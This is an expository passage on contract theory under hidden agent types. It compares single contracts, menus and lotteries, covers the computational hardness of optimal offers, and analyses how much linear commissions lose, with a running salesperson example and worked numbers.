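The upper limits in the table come from a guarantee for linear contracts. To show that some problems reach these limits, the paper adds outcomes that are worthless but reveal effort, like the letters of thanks in the salesperson example. Suppose a low-cost salesperson who works gets a letter with probability 0.01, a high-cost one who works gets a letter with probability 0.03, and shirkers never get one. A single contract that pays 120 per letter then gives the two types 1.2 and 3.6 in expectation, which are exactly their costs of working, so the company earns the whole welfare of 5.6.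 A commission doesn't depend on letters, so the best one still earns the company 4.0. The same method works in any problem, and it turns a gap between the welfare and what linear contracts earn into a gap between what single contracts and linear contracts earn.

If both types get letters with probability 0.01 when they work, the company needs to know which type it faces to earn 5.6 again. It would then pay the low-cost type 120 per letter and the high-cost type 360. If it doesn't know the type, it earns only 4.4, the same as a company that sees the action but not the type. To make this gap as wide as possible, the paper adds a type who achieves nothing, yet produces the revealing outcome half the time. A principal who recognises him pays him nothing, but if she can't recognise him, paying for that outcome becomes so expensive that she can hardly do it.

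### How much a menu can add

The 2020 paper did not settle how large the gap between the best menu and the best single contract can be. It proved a gap of 2 with an example that has many kinds of specialist. Here is a version with ten kinds. A company wants any one of ten products, each worth 100. Nine times in ten it faces a specialist, who can make only one of the products, at a cost of 90. The ten kinds of specialist are equally likely. One time in ten it faces a generalist, who makes one of the ten products at random, at a cost of 9.

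The company can offer a menu of ten contracts, each of which pays 90 for one product and nothing for the others. A specialist picks the contract for his own product, and the company keeps 10. The generalist expects to earn 9 from any of the contracts, which just covers his cost, and the company keeps 91. On average, the company keeps 18.1.

If the company merges the ten contracts into one that pays 90 for any product, the generalist always collects 90 and the company keeps 10. Paying for fewer products doesn't help, because each product the company drops saves 0.9 on the generalist and loses 0.9 on the specialists, so the best single contract earns the company 10. As the number of products grows, with costs and probabilities adjusted to match, the ratio approaches 2.

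The paper asked whether a single contract always achieves some constant fraction of the best menu's value. Guruganesh and colleagues proved in 2023 that it doesn't. The ratio of the best menu's value to the best single contract's grows in proportion to n in one family of problems with three types, and to log T in another with only two actions.

In the family with three types, one type is productive, but the principal can earn much from him only by paying heavily for a worthless outcome that reveals his effort. An opportunist can produce this outcome at no cost, so a single contract that pays for it gives him money for almost nothing. With a menu, the principal can add a second contract that pays for an outcome only the opportunist can produce, and set the payment so that he likes this contract as much as the first. She then breaks even on him. The third type always produces one particular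 worthless outcome, and is included only to stop the principal from paying for that outcome.

In the other family, each type has his own revealing outcome. He produces the one valuable outcome or his own revealing one if he works, but often produces the revealing outcomes of other types if he idles. A menu can offer each type a modest payment for the valuable outcome and a bonus for his own revealing one. A single contract would have to offer many of these bonuses, and most types would then idle and collect the ones meant for others. The principal can't rely on paying only for the valuable outcome either, because the types need very different payments before they will work.

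With equal costs and equally likely types, the worst-case ratio between a menu and a single contract is thus at least of order n or log T, whichever is larger, and at most of order n log T. Whether the ratio can reach this upper bound is an open question.

The worst cases are very unusual problems. The construction with three types starts at n = 12, where the productive type and the opportunist together turn up about once in 10²⁶ draws. So the results rule out a general guarantee for single contracts, but they are weak evidence that an ordinary company loses much by offering one.

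### When a menu adds nothing

When there are only two outcomes, a deterministic menu has no advantage over the best single contract. Castiglioni and colleagues prove this for types that differ in both costs and probabilities, extending a 2020 result for types with the same costs. The proof replaces any incentive-compatible menu with one contract that pays nothing for failure. For success, the contract pays the menu's highest payment for success or the extra value of a success to the principal, whichever is smaller.

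Suppose first that every type keeps taking the same action. Each type could have picked the entry with the highest payment for success, so his own entry must have paid him at least as much as the new contract does. The principal therefore pays no more than before.

The types may also change their actions under the new contract. If a type's old entry paid no more for success than a success is worth to the principal, the new contract rewards success at least as strongly, so he will switch only to an action that succeeds at least as often. This can't hurt her, because she never pays more for a success than it adds. If his old entry paid more than a success is worth to her, she earned no more from him than the value of a failure, and she earns at least that much under the new contract.

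The same argument works with more than two outcomes if type and effort matter only through a single number. Suppose that monthly sales can take many values, but every month is either good or bad. A salesperson's type and effort affect how often he has a good month, but not the distribution of sales within good months or within bad ones. If good months are worth more on average, the company should pay only for the sales figure that most strongly indicates a good month, and a single contract again does as well as any menu. The specialists violate this separability condition, because each of them makes a different product.

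Gottlieb and Moreira studied this question in a model that allows any relation between types and effort levels. They found several conditions under which the best menu is a single contract, as Guruganesh and colleagues note. A deterministic menu of linear contracts also does no better than a single contract, whatever the number of outcomes, because every type picks the largest share on offer.

### How much lotteries can add

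Lotteries can help even with two outcomes. This example is adapted from one in the 2023 paper. A sale is worth 100. An ambitious salesperson sells with probability 0.4 if he works, at a cost of 36, and otherwise never sells. A steady one sells with probability 0.05 if he doesn't work and 0.1 if he does, at a cost of 2.5. The company thinks the salesperson is equally likely to be either type.

With a commission of 90 per cent, both types work, but the company keeps only 4 from the ambitious type and 1 from the steady one. With a commission of 50 per cent, the ambitious type doesn't work and the company keeps 5 from the steady type. With no commission, the company still keeps 5 from the steady type, who makes half as many sales as at 50 per cent but leaves the company all of the revenue. All three options average 2.5 across the two types, and no other single contract or deterministic menu does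 better.

The company could instead offer a choice between a certain commission of 50 per cent and a lottery that gives a one-in-three chance of a 90 per cent commission and otherwise nothing. The steady type expects to gain 2.5 from the certain commission and about 2.17 from the lottery, so he takes the certain commission. The ambitious type gains nothing from either, since even 90 per cent only covers his cost, and by the usual convention he takes the lottery. The company's average rises to about 3.17 because the lottery sometimes gets the ambitious type to work without making the high commission too tempting for the steady type.

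Guruganesh and colleagues show that the gain from lotteries can grow in proportion to the number of types. Their worst case has T types with 2T + 3 actions each and only two outcomes, so deterministic menus are no better than a single linear contract. But if each type has only one action besides doing nothing, lotteries over linear contracts gain at most a constant factor over the best linear contract.

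The earlier warning about risk neutrality applies here too. The salesperson also has to trust the company to run the lottery honestly, even though the company would sometimes save money by cheating.

### Why many types make the best offer hard to compute

The linear-programming method described earlier needs a separate program for each way of assigning actions to types. There are nᵀ assignments, so every extra type multiplies the number of programs by n.

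Finding the best single contract or deterministic menu is NP-hard in general. Unless P = NP, no algorithm can do it in polynomial time, even if it avoids going through all the assignments. An algorithm runs in polynomial time if its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size.

The 2020 proof translates a known hard problem about networks into a contract problem. In the network problem, each point has links to at most three others. One has to choose as few points as possible so that every point is either chosen or linked to a chosen one. In the contract problem, each point becomes an outcome worth 1 to the principal, and it also gives rise to two types:

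- A worker can produce the outcome of his own point or of a linked one, at a cost of 1/2. He works if at least one of these outcomes pays 1/2.
- A collector produces the outcome of his own point for free. Any payment for it is wasted on him.

The principal wants to pay for as few outcomes as possible while still giving every worker a reason to work, which is the same problem as the network problem. The construction needs only five actions.

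It also shows that getting close to the optimum can be hard. In these problems, it is NP-hard to tell whether the best offer earns at least 0.67820 or at most 0.67802. These values differ by only about 0.03 per cent, so this proof alone does not rule out a fast algorithm that always gets 99.9 per cent of the optimum. Stronger hardness results for single contracts match the guarantees for linear contracts and are covered with them.

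Castiglioni and colleagues prove a much stronger result for deterministic menus. Even with four outcomes and a constant number of actions, it is NP-hard to guarantee any constant fraction of the best menu's value, however small. Their proof uses two worthless outcomes as the axes of a plane. Each type has a main action that points in its own direction on this plane, and a contract that pays in that direction makes the action attractive. Types linked in a network can also imitate each other's directions with weaker actions. If the principal tries to earn a lot from both of two linked types, at least one of them prefers the other's contract. The types from which she earns a lot therefore have no links between them, and finding a large set of such types is a classic hard problem.

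Gan and colleagues collect results showing that finding the best single contract or deterministic menu is computationally hard, even if types differ only in their costs or only in their outcome probabilities. In both cases, a polynomial-time algorithm finds a near-optimal menu of lotteries.

### The cases that stay easy

If there are only a few types, it is practical to go through every assignment of actions to types. With three types and five actions, there are 125. For a single contract, each assignment gives a linear program with m unknown payments. For a deterministic menu, the linear program has Tm unknown payments, and its constraints also stop each type from claiming to be another and then taking any action.

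With only a few outcomes, a single contract is easy to optimise even for many types. For each type and each pair of actions, the contracts that make that type indifferent between the two actions form a flat surface in the space of payment lists. Together these surfaces divide the space into regions. Within a region no type changes his action, so the principal does best at one of the corners. With 100 types, five actions and three outcomes, there are 1,003 surfaces, counting the three where a payment is zero, and at most about 168 million corners, which a computer can check. The number of ways to assign actions to types in the same problem has 70 digits. With ten outcomes, the limit on the number of corners rises above 10²³, which is too many to check.

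The method doesn't carry over to menus, because a menu for T types has Tm payments, instead of the m in a single contract. This doesn't matter with two outcomes, since the best single contract is then as good as the best menu. Castiglioni and colleagues leave open whether a fast exact algorithm exists for menus with three outcomes.

For any fixed number of outcomes, they do give an approximation scheme for menus with an additive error. Scale rewards and costs to lie between 0 and 1, and choose an acceptable error δ. The algorithm finds a menu within δ of the best one, in a time that is polynomial once δ and the number of outcomes are fixed. The argument goes as follows:

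1. Start from an optimal menu. It can make large expected payments only to rare types, since the principal would otherwise lose money.
2. Give these rare types contracts meant for others, and round the remaining payments down to a coarse grid. The number of different contracts now depends on δ and the number of outcomes, but not on the number of types.
3. The rounding may tempt some types to lie or to change their actions for a small gain. Mix a small share of the principal's reward into every contract and let each type pick his favourite. The types now lean towards actions the principal likes, which keeps her loss small.
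4. A good menu with a limited number of contracts therefore exists, and the algorithm finds one by checking corners, as in the case of a single contract.

This is compatible with the result that no constant fraction is achievable. In the hard problems behind that result, the most the principal can earn shrinks with the cube of the number of types, so a fixed error of δ eventually exceeds it. Unless P = NP, the running time of such a scheme also has to grow faster than any power of 1/δ. With four outcomes and an error of 0.1, the paper's bound on the number of different contracts is about 10²⁶, so the scheme is important for the theory but impractical. If the number of outcomes can grow as well, even a scheme of this kind is impossible unless P = NP.

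The table brings together earnings and computation.

| | Single contract | Deterministic menu | Menu of lotteries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Largest proven gain over the simpler offer to its left | | order n with three types; order log T with two actions | order T, with about 2T actions |
| Many types, many outcomes | NP-hard, even to get very close | NP-hard, even to get a constant fraction | within any ε of the supremum in polynomial time |
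| Few types | exact, with nᵀ linear programs | exact, with nᵀ linear programs | as above |
| Many types, four or more outcomes but still few | exact, by checking corners | no constant fraction; additive scheme | as above |
| Many types, three outcomes | exact, by checking corners | exact solution open; additive scheme | as above |
| Many types, two outcomes | exact, by checking corners | same value as the best single contract | as above; may earn more |

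A principal who doesn't want to use lotteries can still compute a near-optimal menu of them for comparison. Its value, plus the allowed error ε, is an upper limit on what any deterministic menu can earn. With few outcomes, she can also compute the best single contract exactly. If that contract's value is close to the upper limit, she can offer it without solving the hard problem of finding the best deterministic menu.

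### Paying to learn the type first

The principal can also try to learn the agent's type before she makes an offer. Gan and colleagues give interviews and internships as examples, and study how much of this information she should buy. In their model, an interview produces a result whose probability depends on the agent's type. The principal updates her beliefs by Bayes' rule and makes the best offer given those beliefs. The agent can't prepare for the interview or fake the result, so the principal only has to weigh the value of the information against its cost.

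In the salesperson example, let q be the company's probability that it faces the low-cost type. The company earns 1.6 + 4.8q if it pays 2 per sale, and 3.2 whatever q is if it pays 6 per sale. Lotteries don't help here, so the company should pay 6 if q is below 1/3 and 2 if q is above 1/3. At q = 1/2, it earns 4.0.

| Chance that the interview identifies the type correctly | q after a favourable result | q after an unfavourable result | Company's average before interview costs |
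|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 0.6 | 0.4 | 4.0 |
| 80% | 0.8 | 0.2 | 4.32 |
| 100% | 1 | 0 | 4.8 |

The interview that is right 60 per cent of the time is worthless, because the company would pay 2 per sale after either result. A perfect interview is worth 0.8, the difference between the type-aware benchmark and the best offer without information, and no interview can be worth more.

Gan and colleagues model the cost of an interview with a convex function h, which assigns a number to every possible belief and tends to be larger for more certain beliefs. The cost is the average of h over the beliefs the interview may lead to, minus h at the original belief. A common choice for h is negative entropy, which makes the cost equal to the expected reduction in uncertainty. The principal chooses the interview that maximises the average of her earnings minus h, subject to the condition that her beliefs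 after the interview average out to her original belief.

With this cost, measured in natural logarithms and in the same units as the company's profit, a perfect interview costs the company 0.69 and leaves it with 4.11. The best interview is less accurate and costs 0.34. It raises the company's average profit to 4.57, which leaves 4.23 after the cost of the interview. It gives a favourable result 61 per cent of the time, and the salesperson is then the low-cost type with probability 0.80. After an unfavourable result, that probability is 0.03.

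Two possible results are enough here because only two contracts are worth offering. More generally, suppose we can divide the set of beliefs into regions where the principal's best earnings are a concave function of her beliefs. In this example, her best earnings follow a straight line on each side of q = 1/3. If two results lead to beliefs in the same region, she can merge them without reducing her average earnings, and the merged interview costs no more. She therefore needs at most one result per region. Given the regions, Gan and colleagues find the best interview by convex programming, in time polynomial in the number of regions. But a problem with many types may have a huge number of regions, and they prove that in general even getting close to the best interview can be NP-hard.

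## Finding the best linear contract

A linear contract pays the agent a share α of the principal's reward, so the principal chooses only one number. Castiglioni, Marchesi and Gatti (2021), in *Bayesian Agency*, point out that this makes the best linear contract easy to compute, even though the best single contract is hard to find when types are hidden.

Choosing a linear contract also requires less information. Let R(θ, a) = F(θ, a)·r be the principal's expected reward when type θ takes action a. If the agent's share is α, the agent expects αR − c and the principal expects (1 − α)R. The outcome probabilities affect these payoffs only through R, so a company that knows a salesperson's average sales under each action doesn't need to know how much those sales vary.

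### The procedure

1. Compute R(θ, a) for every type and action.
2. For each type, draw the line αR − c for every action, with α running from 0 to 1. The height of the line is what the agent expects from that action.
3. Trace the highest line at each α. This is the type's upper envelope, and its corners are the shares at which he changes his action.
4. Put the corners of all the types on one list and add α = 0.
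5. For each share on the list, average the expected rewards of the actions the types take, weighting each type by its probability, and multiply by 1 − α.
6. Keep the share with the largest result.

In the three-action example from Dütting and colleagues, the envelope for a single type is formed by the lines 0, 4α − 1 and 6α − 2. The agent does nothing until α reaches 1/4, then takes action 2, and switches to action 3 at α = 1/2. The principal earns 3/4 × 4 = 3 at the first corner and 1/2 × 6 = 3 at the second. The best unrestricted contract earns the principal 3.5.

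Some actions never appear on the envelope. If the agent had a fourth action with expected reward 5 and cost 1.6, its line would lie below the envelope at every share, so no linear contract could get him to take it.

### Why the corners are enough

The slope of each line is an expected reward. As *Simple versus Optimal Contracts* (2018) explains for a single type, the envelope is convex, so its slope rises with α. A larger share therefore never leads any type to an action with a lower expected reward.

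Now take two neighbouring shares on the combined list. No type changes his action between them, so the average expected reward is a constant R̄. The principal earns (1 − α)R̄, which falls as α rises, so she does best at the left end of the interval. Some types may be indifferent between two actions at that end, but by the tie-breaking convention they take the one with the higher expected reward, which is also the one they take just to the right. The principal therefore earns (1 − α)R̄ at the left end too. A share of 1 leaves her nothing, so no share beats the best one on the list.

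Paying nothing (α = 0) can be the best linear contract even when it isn't a corner, because a salesperson who shirks still makes a sale one time in five. If working cost both types 4.8, the only corner would be at α = 0.8, where the company would earn 1.6, less than the 2 it would earn by paying nothing. In their 2020 paper, Guruganesh and colleagues leave out α = 0 unless it is a corner, on the grounds that an unpaid agent has no reason to do anything useful.

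A type with n actions has at most n − 1 corners, so for T types the list contains at most (n − 1)T + 1 shares. With 100 types and five actions, that is at most 401 shares, whatever the number of outcomes. The previous section's search for the best single contract had up to 168 million corners for the same types and actions, with only three outcomes.

The principal can sort the corners and go through them from left to right, updating the average reward instead of recomputing it at each share. Whenever type θ switches action, she adds μ(θ) times the increase in his expected reward. Computing the expected rewards takes time of order nmT, and sorting the lines and corners takes time of order nT log(nT).

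The procedure needs a different way to find corners if an agent has too many actions to list. An agent who can do any combination of 30 tasks, for example, has more than a billion actions. *On Supermodular Contracts and Dense Subgraphs* (2023) gives a divide-and-conquer method for one agent. The method takes his best actions at two shares and computes the share at which he is indifferent between them. If some third action is better for him there, the method repeats the step on each side of that share. The number of best actions it computes is proportional to the number of corners. *Combinatorial Contracts Through Demand Types* (2026) states that such a search is fast if there are few corners and the agent's best action at a given share is easy to compute. *The Complexity of Continuous Contract Design over Polymatroids* (2026) applies the idea to an agent with a continuum of actions. If his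 costs are linear and his action has n components, at most n + n(n − 1)/2 candidate corners need checking, or 210 for n = 20.

### The salesperson's commission

In the salesperson example, shirking brings in an expected 2 and working brings in 8. The low-cost type's lines are 2α and 8α − 1.2, which cross at α = 0.2. The high-cost type's are 2α and 8α − 3.6, which cross at α = 0.6.

| Share | Low-cost type | High-cost type | Average expected reward | Company's utility |
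|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | shirks | shirks | 2 | 2 |
| 0.2 | works | shirks | 5 | 4 |
| 0.6 | works | works | 8 | 3.2 |

The company should offer a commission of 20 per cent.

Averaging the two envelopes gives a check on the arithmetic. The slope of the average envelope is the average expected reward, which here is 2 up to a share of 0.2, then 5 up to 0.6, then 8. The height at α = 1 is therefore 0.2 × 2 + 0.4 × 5 + 0.4 × 8 = 5.6. This height always equals the welfare, because an agent who keeps the whole reward chooses the action with the largest expected reward minus cost.

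When the company chooses a 20 per cent commission, the high-cost type makes no effort. His effort would add 6 to the expected reward at a cost of 3.6, so the company and the salesperson together lose 2.4 when the salesperson is this type, or 1.2 on average. The company accepts this because it can't raise the commission for the high-cost type alone. A 60 per cent commission would earn it 1.6 more from him but 3.2 less from the low-cost type, who already works for 20 per cent.

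No other single contract earns more than the best linear one in this example. As shown earlier, the company should pay only for a successful sale. A sale is worth 10, so paying s for it is the same as paying a share of s/10. If s is above 10, the company loses money on every sale. The remaining contracts are all linear, with shares between 0 and 1, and the best of them earns 4. With more outcomes, the best linear contract may earn much less than the best single contract, and the next section covers how much less.

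### Offering several shares

Every type takes the largest share in a deterministic menu of linear contracts, so the menu is no better than offering that share alone. This happens because expected rewards are never negative, so no type's envelope slopes down as the share rises. If the company offers 20 and 60 per cent, the low-cost type can get 0.4 or 3.6 and the high-cost type can get 0.4 or 1.2. Both take 60 per cent, and the company earns 3.2.

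Lotteries over shares can separate types, because types may disagree about whether a small chance of a large share beats a moderate share for certain. In the previous section's example, the company raised its average from 2.5 to 3.17 by offering a choice between a certain 50 per cent share and a one-in-three chance of a 90 per cent share. The steady type values the 50 per cent share at 2.5 and the 90 per cent share at 6.5, so he keeps the certain share as long as the chance of the larger one is no more than 2.5/6.5, or about 38 per cent. Raising the chance to that level increases the average to 3.27, the most that any menu of lotteries over shares can earn here. If the chance were any higher, the company would have to give the steady type more than it gained from the ambitious one.

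This doesn't work with the low-cost and high-cost types. The high-cost type makes some sales by luck, so he values a guaranteed 20 per cent at 0.4 and would give it up only for at least a one-in-three chance of 60 per cent. The low-cost type values that chance at 1.2, three times what he gets from a guaranteed 20 per cent, so he takes the lottery too. The company could raise the guaranteed share to stop him from choosing the lottery, but the high-cost type would then want a better lottery. The two types separate only when the guaranteed share reaches 60 per cent, where the company has nothing to gain.

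In their 2023 paper, Guruganesh and colleagues show that the best menu of lotteries needs only α = 0, the corners and, for each type, at most one share above the last corner. If a lottery includes a share between two neighbouring corners, the principal can move its probability to those corners while keeping the average share the same. Each type's utility is linear between the corners, so every type still prefers the same lottery. The principal doesn't lose, because each type produces at least as much at the upper corner. The best menu can therefore be found with a single linear program whose size is polynomial in n and T.

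They also find that a lottery may need to include shares above 1, at which the principal pays out more than she receives. The salesperson example shows this if the high-cost type has one more option, which is to chase a giant deal with an expected reward of 80 at a cost of 90. He would never do this for a share of 1 or less, and with shares in that range the company still can't earn more than 4.0. But suppose that the company offers a choice between a certain 20 per cent and a lottery with

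- a 10 per cent chance of a 60 per cent commission,
- a 0.1 per cent chance of a 500 per cent commission,
- no commission otherwise.

The high-cost type values the lottery at 0.1 × 1.2 + 0.001 × 310 = 0.43, so he prefers it to the 0.4 he would get from the certain share. The low-cost type can't land the giant deal and values the lottery at just under 0.4, so he keeps the certain share. The company now earns about 1.80 from the high-cost type instead of 1.60, and its average rises to 4.10. The tiny chance of a huge commission lets the company pay the high-cost type without tempting the low-cost type. As of 2023, it was an open question how much a principal can lose by ruling out shares above 1.

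With T equally likely types, lotteries can earn at most T times as much as the best linear contract. This is because at least one type contributes 1/T or more of the lotteries' total, and the principal can offer everyone the best share for that type. The example that comes within a constant factor of this limit gives each type a lottery between two equally likely shares, which are far apart for the first type and closer together for each later type. Each type's costs and rewards make him prefer his own lottery. In suitable units, he gains 1.75 from it and 1.5 from any other. At any single share, only a few types produce much, so a linear contract earns little on average.

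The example is extreme. With ten types, the lowest positive corner is at a share of 95 per cent, the next at 99.75 per cent, and 20 more lie between that and 100 per cent. If each type can only work or produce nothing, the gain is at most a constant factor, as the previous section noted. A lottery that gets a lot from a type who needs a large share also gives a lot to types who need less. To get a lot from each of many types with very different requirements, the principal would need lotteries whose probabilities add up to more than one.

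### Common errors

The company has to work out what each type would do at a given share before it averages over the types. If it instead averages the types first, it gets a salesperson whose cost of working is 2.4 and whose corner is at 0.4, and it expects to earn 0.6 × 8 = 4.8. But at a share of 40 per cent, the low-cost type works and the high-cost type shirks, so the company earns 4.8 from one and 1.2 from the other. The average is 3.0, which is less than it would earn at either type's actual corner. Averaging the two types' best shares, 20 and 60 per cent, also gives 40 per cent.

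Another error is to confuse linear contracts with affine ones, which add a fixed payment or fee. Suppose the company also receives 5 from existing customers whether or not the salesperson makes a sale. A 20 per cent share of all revenue would then pay him 1 for a failure and 3 for a success. He has the same reason to work as before, but the company pays him 1 more and keeps an average of 8. If it pays him 20 per cent of new sales only, it keeps an average of 9. This second contract is affine in total revenue, with a share of 20 per cent and a fee of 1. The principal can avoid this error by subtracting the smallest possible reward from all the rewards before she looks for corners.

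The argument that every type takes the largest share also fails for affine contracts, such as those in Laffont and Tirole's menu, because a salesperson may prefer a smaller share with a higher fixed payment. For example, if the company offered a choice between 20 per cent and a flat 0.4, the high-cost type would be willing to take the flat payment. But he would shirk and cost the company 0.4 under either contract.

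Gottlieb and Moreira give an example in which flat pay helps because the principal can see effort. One type succeeds two times in three at a cost of 1, and the other succeeds one time in three at a cost of 2/3. The principal pays the first type 1.5 for a success and the second a flat 2/3 for working, so each just covers his cost, and neither wants the other's contract. If she couldn't see effort, both types would take the flat payment and do nothing.

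Relying on exact ties is also risky. If the low-cost type breaks the tie at 20 per cent by shirking, the company's average falls from 4 to 1.6. Paying slightly more than the corner is much safer than paying slightly less, because the company earns 3.995 at 20.1 per cent but only 1.602 at 19.9 per cent. He also shirks at 20 per cent if the company has underestimated his cost. If working actually costs him 1.26, for example, his corner is at 21 per cent. A commission of 22 per cent would keep him working at any cost up to 1.32 and would lower the company's average by only 0.1. A more general version of this margin protects a principal whose agent chooses only approximately his best action.

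For the same reason, a principal who wants a round number should round up. A larger share never lowers anyone's expected reward, so rounding a corner up by δ costs her at most δ times the average expected reward at that corner. If the company rounds 0.2 to a multiple of 0.03, rounding up to 0.21 costs it 0.05, while rounding down to 0.18 costs it 2.36.

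## How much a linear contract can lose

A linear contract pays every type of agent the same share of the reward, so it can't pay extra for an outcome that is worthless but informative, like the customer's letter of thanks. The multiplicative loss from these restrictions is the most the principal could earn divided by what she earns from the best linear contract. In the worst cases, this loss grows with the number of actions and the number of types. Those cases are peculiar, though, because the agent's costs use up nearly everything he produces.

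### One known type

*Simple versus Optimal Contracts* proves that if the principal knows the agent's type, the loss is at most n, the number of actions. The proof uses the corners of the agent's envelope. At each corner, he is indifferent between an old action and a new one with a higher expected reward. Switching raises welfare by the extra reward minus the extra cost. Because the agent is indifferent, the principal gets all of this gain, so her utility at the corner is at least as large as the gain.

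An agent who kept the whole reward would take the action with the largest welfare. As his share rises from 0 to 1, he starts with the action he takes when paid nothing and switches at each corner until he reaches the welfare-maximizing one. So the largest welfare equals the expected reward of the first action plus the welfare gains from at most n − 1 switches. The best linear contract earns at least as much as each of these amounts, so it earns at least 1/n of that welfare. No contract of any kind can earn more than the welfare.

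The limit of n is tight. In the paper's example, each action produces its own reward with certainty, and the rewards grow by a constant factor. With four actions and a factor of ten, the numbers are as follows.

| Job | Reward | Cost | Reward minus cost | Share at which the agent takes the job | Principal's utility at that share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 2 | 10 | 8.1 | 1.9 | 0.9 | 1 |
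| 3 | 100 | 97.2 | 2.8 | 0.99 | 1 |
| 4 | 1,000 | 996.3 | 3.7 | 0.999 | 1 |

Each job is worth ten times as much as the one before, but under a linear contract the principal has to give up nine-tenths of her remaining share to get it, so she earns 1 from every job. With an unrestricted contract, she could pay 996.3 for the reward of 1,000 and nothing for the others, and keep 3.7. If the rewards grew by a factor of a million instead of ten, she would keep almost 4.

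Part of this loss arises because the contract must be linear, not just affine. If the principal keeps the first 1 of reward and gives the agent a 0.999 share of the rest, the agent still does job 4 and she earns 1.999. She could still earn nearly twice as much with an unrestricted contract.

The example needs enormous differences between the jobs. If the highest expected reward is H times the lowest positive one, the loss is at most of order log H, however many actions there are. Dütting and colleagues prove this by grouping actions whose expected rewards are within a factor of two of each other and treating each group roughly as a single action. They prove a similar limit of order log C when the highest cost is C times the lowest positive one. They conclude that linear contracts do badly only when the number of actions, the spread of rewards and the spread of costs are all large. The loss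 can be about n even with only three outcomes.

Other natural restrictions can be just as costly. A principal might want a contract that never pays less for a better outcome, so that a salesperson has no reason to hide or cancel orders. Even the best such contract can lose a factor of n − 1 compared with the best unrestricted one.

### Private types and repeated cost gaps

With T types, the same argument applies to the average envelope, which has up to (n − 1)T corners. At each corner some type switches to a more productive action, and the principal earns at least the resulting gain in welfare, weighted by that type's probability. So the welfare is at most (n − 1)T + 1 times what the principal earns from the best linear contract.

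Guruganesh and colleagues improve this to order n log T when all types face the same action costs and are equally likely. Their proof relies on cost gaps, the differences in cost between one action and the next. If all types have the same costs, then each gap occurs T times, once for each type. The argument is as follows, in a slightly simplified form:

1. Take one step, say from working part-time to working full-time, which costs every type the same extra amount. A type takes this step once his share of the extra output covers the extra cost, so the types who gain the most output take it at the lowest shares.
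2. By the time the k-th type takes the step, k types have taken it, and each of them has added at least as much output as the k-th.
3. The principal keeps the same fraction of everybody's output. Her utility at this corner is therefore at least k times the welfare gain from the k-th type's step.
4. Turned around, the k-th gain is at most 1/k of what the best linear contract earns. The gains from this step, added over all types, come to at most 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/T times that amount, and this sum grows like log T.
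5. There are n − 1 such steps, which gives n log T.

If a type never takes some action, one can raise that action's expected reward for him until its line just touches his envelope. This changes neither the welfare nor the value of any linear contract, and the count then works for every type.

For five actions and 100 equally likely types, the argument gives these limits on the ratio between the welfare and the best linear contract.

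| Action costs | Largest possible ratio |
|---|---|
| Different for every type | 401 |
| Same for every type | 21.7 |
| Same for every type and rising in equal steps | 7.6 |

In the last row, all 400 corners have the same cost gap, so they form one series instead of four. Equal gaps are a natural assumption if each action is a number of hours worked at a constant cost per hour.

The order n log T is the best possible for shared costs. In the example that proves it, each step adds slightly more output than it costs. The second type's surplus is half the first's, the third type's is a third of the first's, and so on. The cost gaps grow very quickly from one step to the next. When t types have taken the latest step, their output is about t times the cost gap, but the principal can keep a fraction proportional to 1/t. She therefore earns about the same at every corner, as with the four jobs,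 while the welfare is the sum of all the surpluses.

If costs differ by type, the gaps need not repeat, and the principal no longer benefits from earlier types who took the same step. Guruganesh and colleagues show that the average envelope of T types with n actions each can then match the envelope of a single type with (n − 1)T + 1 actions. That single type's actions could be a long list of jobs like the four above, so the loss can be of order nT.

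### Two actions and many types

Many types can cause a large loss even if each type has only two actions. Castiglioni and colleagues prove this in their 2021 paper with T types, numbered k = 1 to T. Type k

- occurs with probability 2^(2k − 2T)/N, where N is the number that makes the probabilities add up to 1;
- can idle at no cost, which produces nothing of value;
- can work at a cost of 2^(−k)·(1 − 2^(−k)), which always produces outcome k, worth 2^(−k) to the principal.

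No type can produce another type's outcome. The principal can therefore pay exactly the cost of working for each outcome, and every type works. From type k she keeps

2^(−k) − 2^(−k)·(1 − 2^(−k)) = 2^(−2k).

Multiplying this by the type's probability gives 2^(−2T)/N, which is the same for every type. Her expected utility is therefore T·2^(−2T)/N. This equals the welfare, so the contract is optimal.

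Under a linear contract, type k works if α is at least 1 − 2^(−k). The only shares worth considering are those at which another type starts to work. At the share 1 − 2^(−j), types 1 to j work and the principal keeps a fraction 2^(−j) of what they produce. Type k's contribution to her expected utility is

2^(2k − 2T)/N · 2^(−j) · 2^(−k) = 2^(k − j) · 2^(−2T)/N.

The factors 2^(k − j) for types k = 1 to j add up to 1 + 1/2 + 1/4 + …, which is less than 2. So no linear contract can earn more than 2·2^(−2T)/N, and the loss is more than T/2.

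With T = 10, N is about 1.333. The best contract earns about 7.15 millionths, five times as much as the best linear contract, which earns about 1.43 millionths. The most valuable type, whose work is worth 1/2, appears about three times in a million. The principal faces type 10, whose work is worth less than a thousandth, three-quarters of the time. To get that type to work under a linear contract, she has to give the agent 99.9 per cent of all rewards.

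The amounts at stake shrink very quickly as T grows. With 100 types, a linear contract loses a factor of 50, but even the best contract earns less than 10⁻⁵⁸. If the rewards were in dollars, the difference would be negligible. This suggests a linear contract might do well if one ignores very small amounts.

### Ignoring very small amounts

Castiglioni and colleagues make this precise with a guarantee that has two parts. Scale the rewards so that none exceeds 1. A contract is a (ρ, g) bi-approximation if it earns at least the optimum divided by ρ, minus g. They prove that for any ρ of at least 2, one of the shares 1/2, 3/4, 7/8 and so on up to 1 − 2^(−I) earns at least

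optimum/ρ − 2^(−ρ/2 + 1),

where I is ρ/2 rounded down. The guarantee does not depend on the number of types, actions or outcomes.

They prove it by adding up welfare gains between neighbouring actions, much as in the case of one known type. A shorter proof uses the average envelope. As the previous section showed, the slope of this envelope at a share α is the average expected reward at that share, written R̄(α), and its height at α = 1 is the welfare.

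1. Divide the line from 0 to 1 at the shares 1/2, 3/4, 7/8 and so on. The stretch that ends at 1 − 2^(−i) has length 2^(−i).
2. R̄ never falls as α rises. Over that stretch, the envelope therefore rises by at most 2^(−i) times R̄ at its right-hand end. This is exactly what the principal earns at the share 1 − 2^(−i), because she keeps a fraction 2^(−i) of the reward.
3. After the last share, there remains a stretch of length 2^(−I). No reward exceeds 1, so the envelope rises by at most 2^(−I) there.
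4. The welfare is therefore at most the sum of what the I shares earn, plus 2^(−I). At least one of the shares must earn (welfare − 2^(−I))/I or more.

Since I is at most ρ/2 and 2^(−I) is at most 2^(−ρ/2 + 1), this is at least the theorem's lower bound. If the welfare is smaller than 2^(−I), that bound is negative and holds trivially.

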